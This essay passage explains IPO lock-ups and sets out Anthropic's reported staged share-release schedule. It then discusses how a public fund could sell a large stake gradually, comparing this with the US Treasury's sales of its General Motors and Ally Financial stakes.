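A lock-up then begins, during which existing owners may not sell. The banks running an IPO ask for one because new investors would pay less if they expected existing owners to sell many shares the next day. In Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, a model prospectus text, the lock-up lasts 180 days and covers the directors, the executives and the holders of substantially all of the company's stock.

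Anthropic chose to release its shares from lock-up in stages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 10% of that group's locked-up holdings on the first trading day. The table lists the later releases described in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

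| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, for staff and directors |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Following year | The rest, in stages after each set of results |

The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including those Anthropic has promised to staff and noteholders. The IPO put 1.127 billion on the market, so the releases up to 2 February would more than double the number of tradable shares.

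If a fund had taken 5% of Anthropic in May, it would have about 820 million shares. Suppose that, on each release date after the first day of trading, the lock-up released the same proportion of every holder's shares. The fund could then sell about 8.5% of its stake by 2 February, or 69 million shares, worth $5.8 billion at the IPO price. It could sell about 90 million more after the annual results.

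Michael Kramer, an investor, argues in the MarketWatch article that so many extra shares could push the price down over the next year. The price has risen since the article appeared, but that was in the week of the listing, and the first of the later releases is still to come. The effect may also be smaller than one would expect from the numbers alone, because Anthropic published the dates in advance and buyers could allow for them in the price they paid.

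A law could exempt a public fund from lock-ups, but this would be unwise. New investors would pay less in the IPO if they feared that the government might sell a large stake the next day, and the fund's remaining shares would lose value too. A fund that needs cash at the listing would do better to sell some shares in the IPO itself, where the banks can find buyers in advance.

### Selling without sinking the price

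After the lock-up, the fund still has to sell slowly. Traders often try to keep their sales below about a tenth of a stock's daily trading volume to avoid driving the price down. If 50 million Anthropic shares traded on a normal day, the fund could sell 5 million a day and would need about eight months to sell 820 million. A fund with ten times as many shares would need more than six years.

A fund with seats on the board would face further limits, because American securities rules restrict sales by "affiliates", meaning people or organisations that can influence control of a company. In any three months, an affiliate can generally sell no more than 1% of the class of shares or one week's average trading volume, whichever is larger. It can sell more through a formal offering with a prospectus. The fund's directors would also know about results and new models before the public did, so the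 fund could not sell whenever it liked. A common solution is for the fund to give a bank written instructions in advance and let the bank carry out the sales without further input from the fund.

Publishing a timetable would also protect the fund from political pressure. If the fund had to sell a tenth of its original stake every six months, it would finish in five years and receive roughly the average price over that period. It would miss the best moment to sell, but politicians could not delay a sale to support the share price before an election.

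### General Motors and Ally Financial

The US Treasury has taken very large stakes in two unlisted companies and later sold them completely. It acquired both stakes during the financial crisis, when it rescued the carmaker General Motors and Ally Financial, a lender then called GMAC that financed many of GM's customers and dealers. Unlike a levy fund, the Treasury paid for its stakes.

| | General Motors | Ally Financial |
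|---|---|---|
| Public money invested | $49.5bn | $17.2bn |
| Treasury's largest stake in the common stock | 60.8% | About 74% |
| IPO | November 2010, at $33 a share | April 2014, at $25 a share |
| Last sale | December 2013 | December 2014 |
| Money recovered | About $39bn | $19.6bn |
| Result | Loss of $10.5bn to $11.2bn | Gain of $2.4bn |

The higher figure for the GM loss includes a claim on the old, bankrupt company that the Treasury wrote off in 2014.

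The Treasury received its GM shares in July 2009, when a new, unlisted company took over the carmaker's main business. It sold 412 million of its 912 million shares for $13.5 billion in the IPO 16 months later, and agreed to a six-month lock-up on the rest. It then needed about $53 for each remaining share to recover all its money, but the price fell below $20 in 2012.

In December 2012 GM bought back 200 million shares from the Treasury at $27.50 each, and the Treasury sold the other 300 million over the following year. By the time it finished, the price was about $40, so the shares it had sold back to GM for $5.5 billion would have been worth about $8 billion. But the Treasury couldn't have known this in 2012, and waiting could just as easily have made the loss larger.

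Ally took longer to list. It filed for an IPO in 2011 but postponed it, and its mortgage subsidiary went bankrupt in 2012. In November 2013 Ally paid the Treasury $5.9 billion for the preferred stock and related rights the Treasury held, which returned about a third of the public money without a sale of common stock.

In January 2014, before Ally was listed, the Treasury sold 410,000 common shares to private investors at $7,375 each, for about $3 billion. Ally later split each share into 310, making the price equivalent to $23.79. The IPO three months after the private sale was priced only 5% higher. The Treasury sold another 95 million shares in the IPO, and sold its last 54.9 million that December at $23.25 each.

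The private sale of Ally shares shows that a government can get close to the market price for a large block of unlisted shares. But Ally was a favourable case. An IPO was near, and the company already published regular accounts because investors traded its bonds. The Treasury also sold only part of its stake and did not insist on a price that would recover its costs, whereas South Korea offered all its NXC shares at once and set a minimum price based on their tax value. A fund that wanted to sell OpenAI shares before the IPO would have a better chance if it followed the Treasury's example and waited until OpenAI had published its prospectus.
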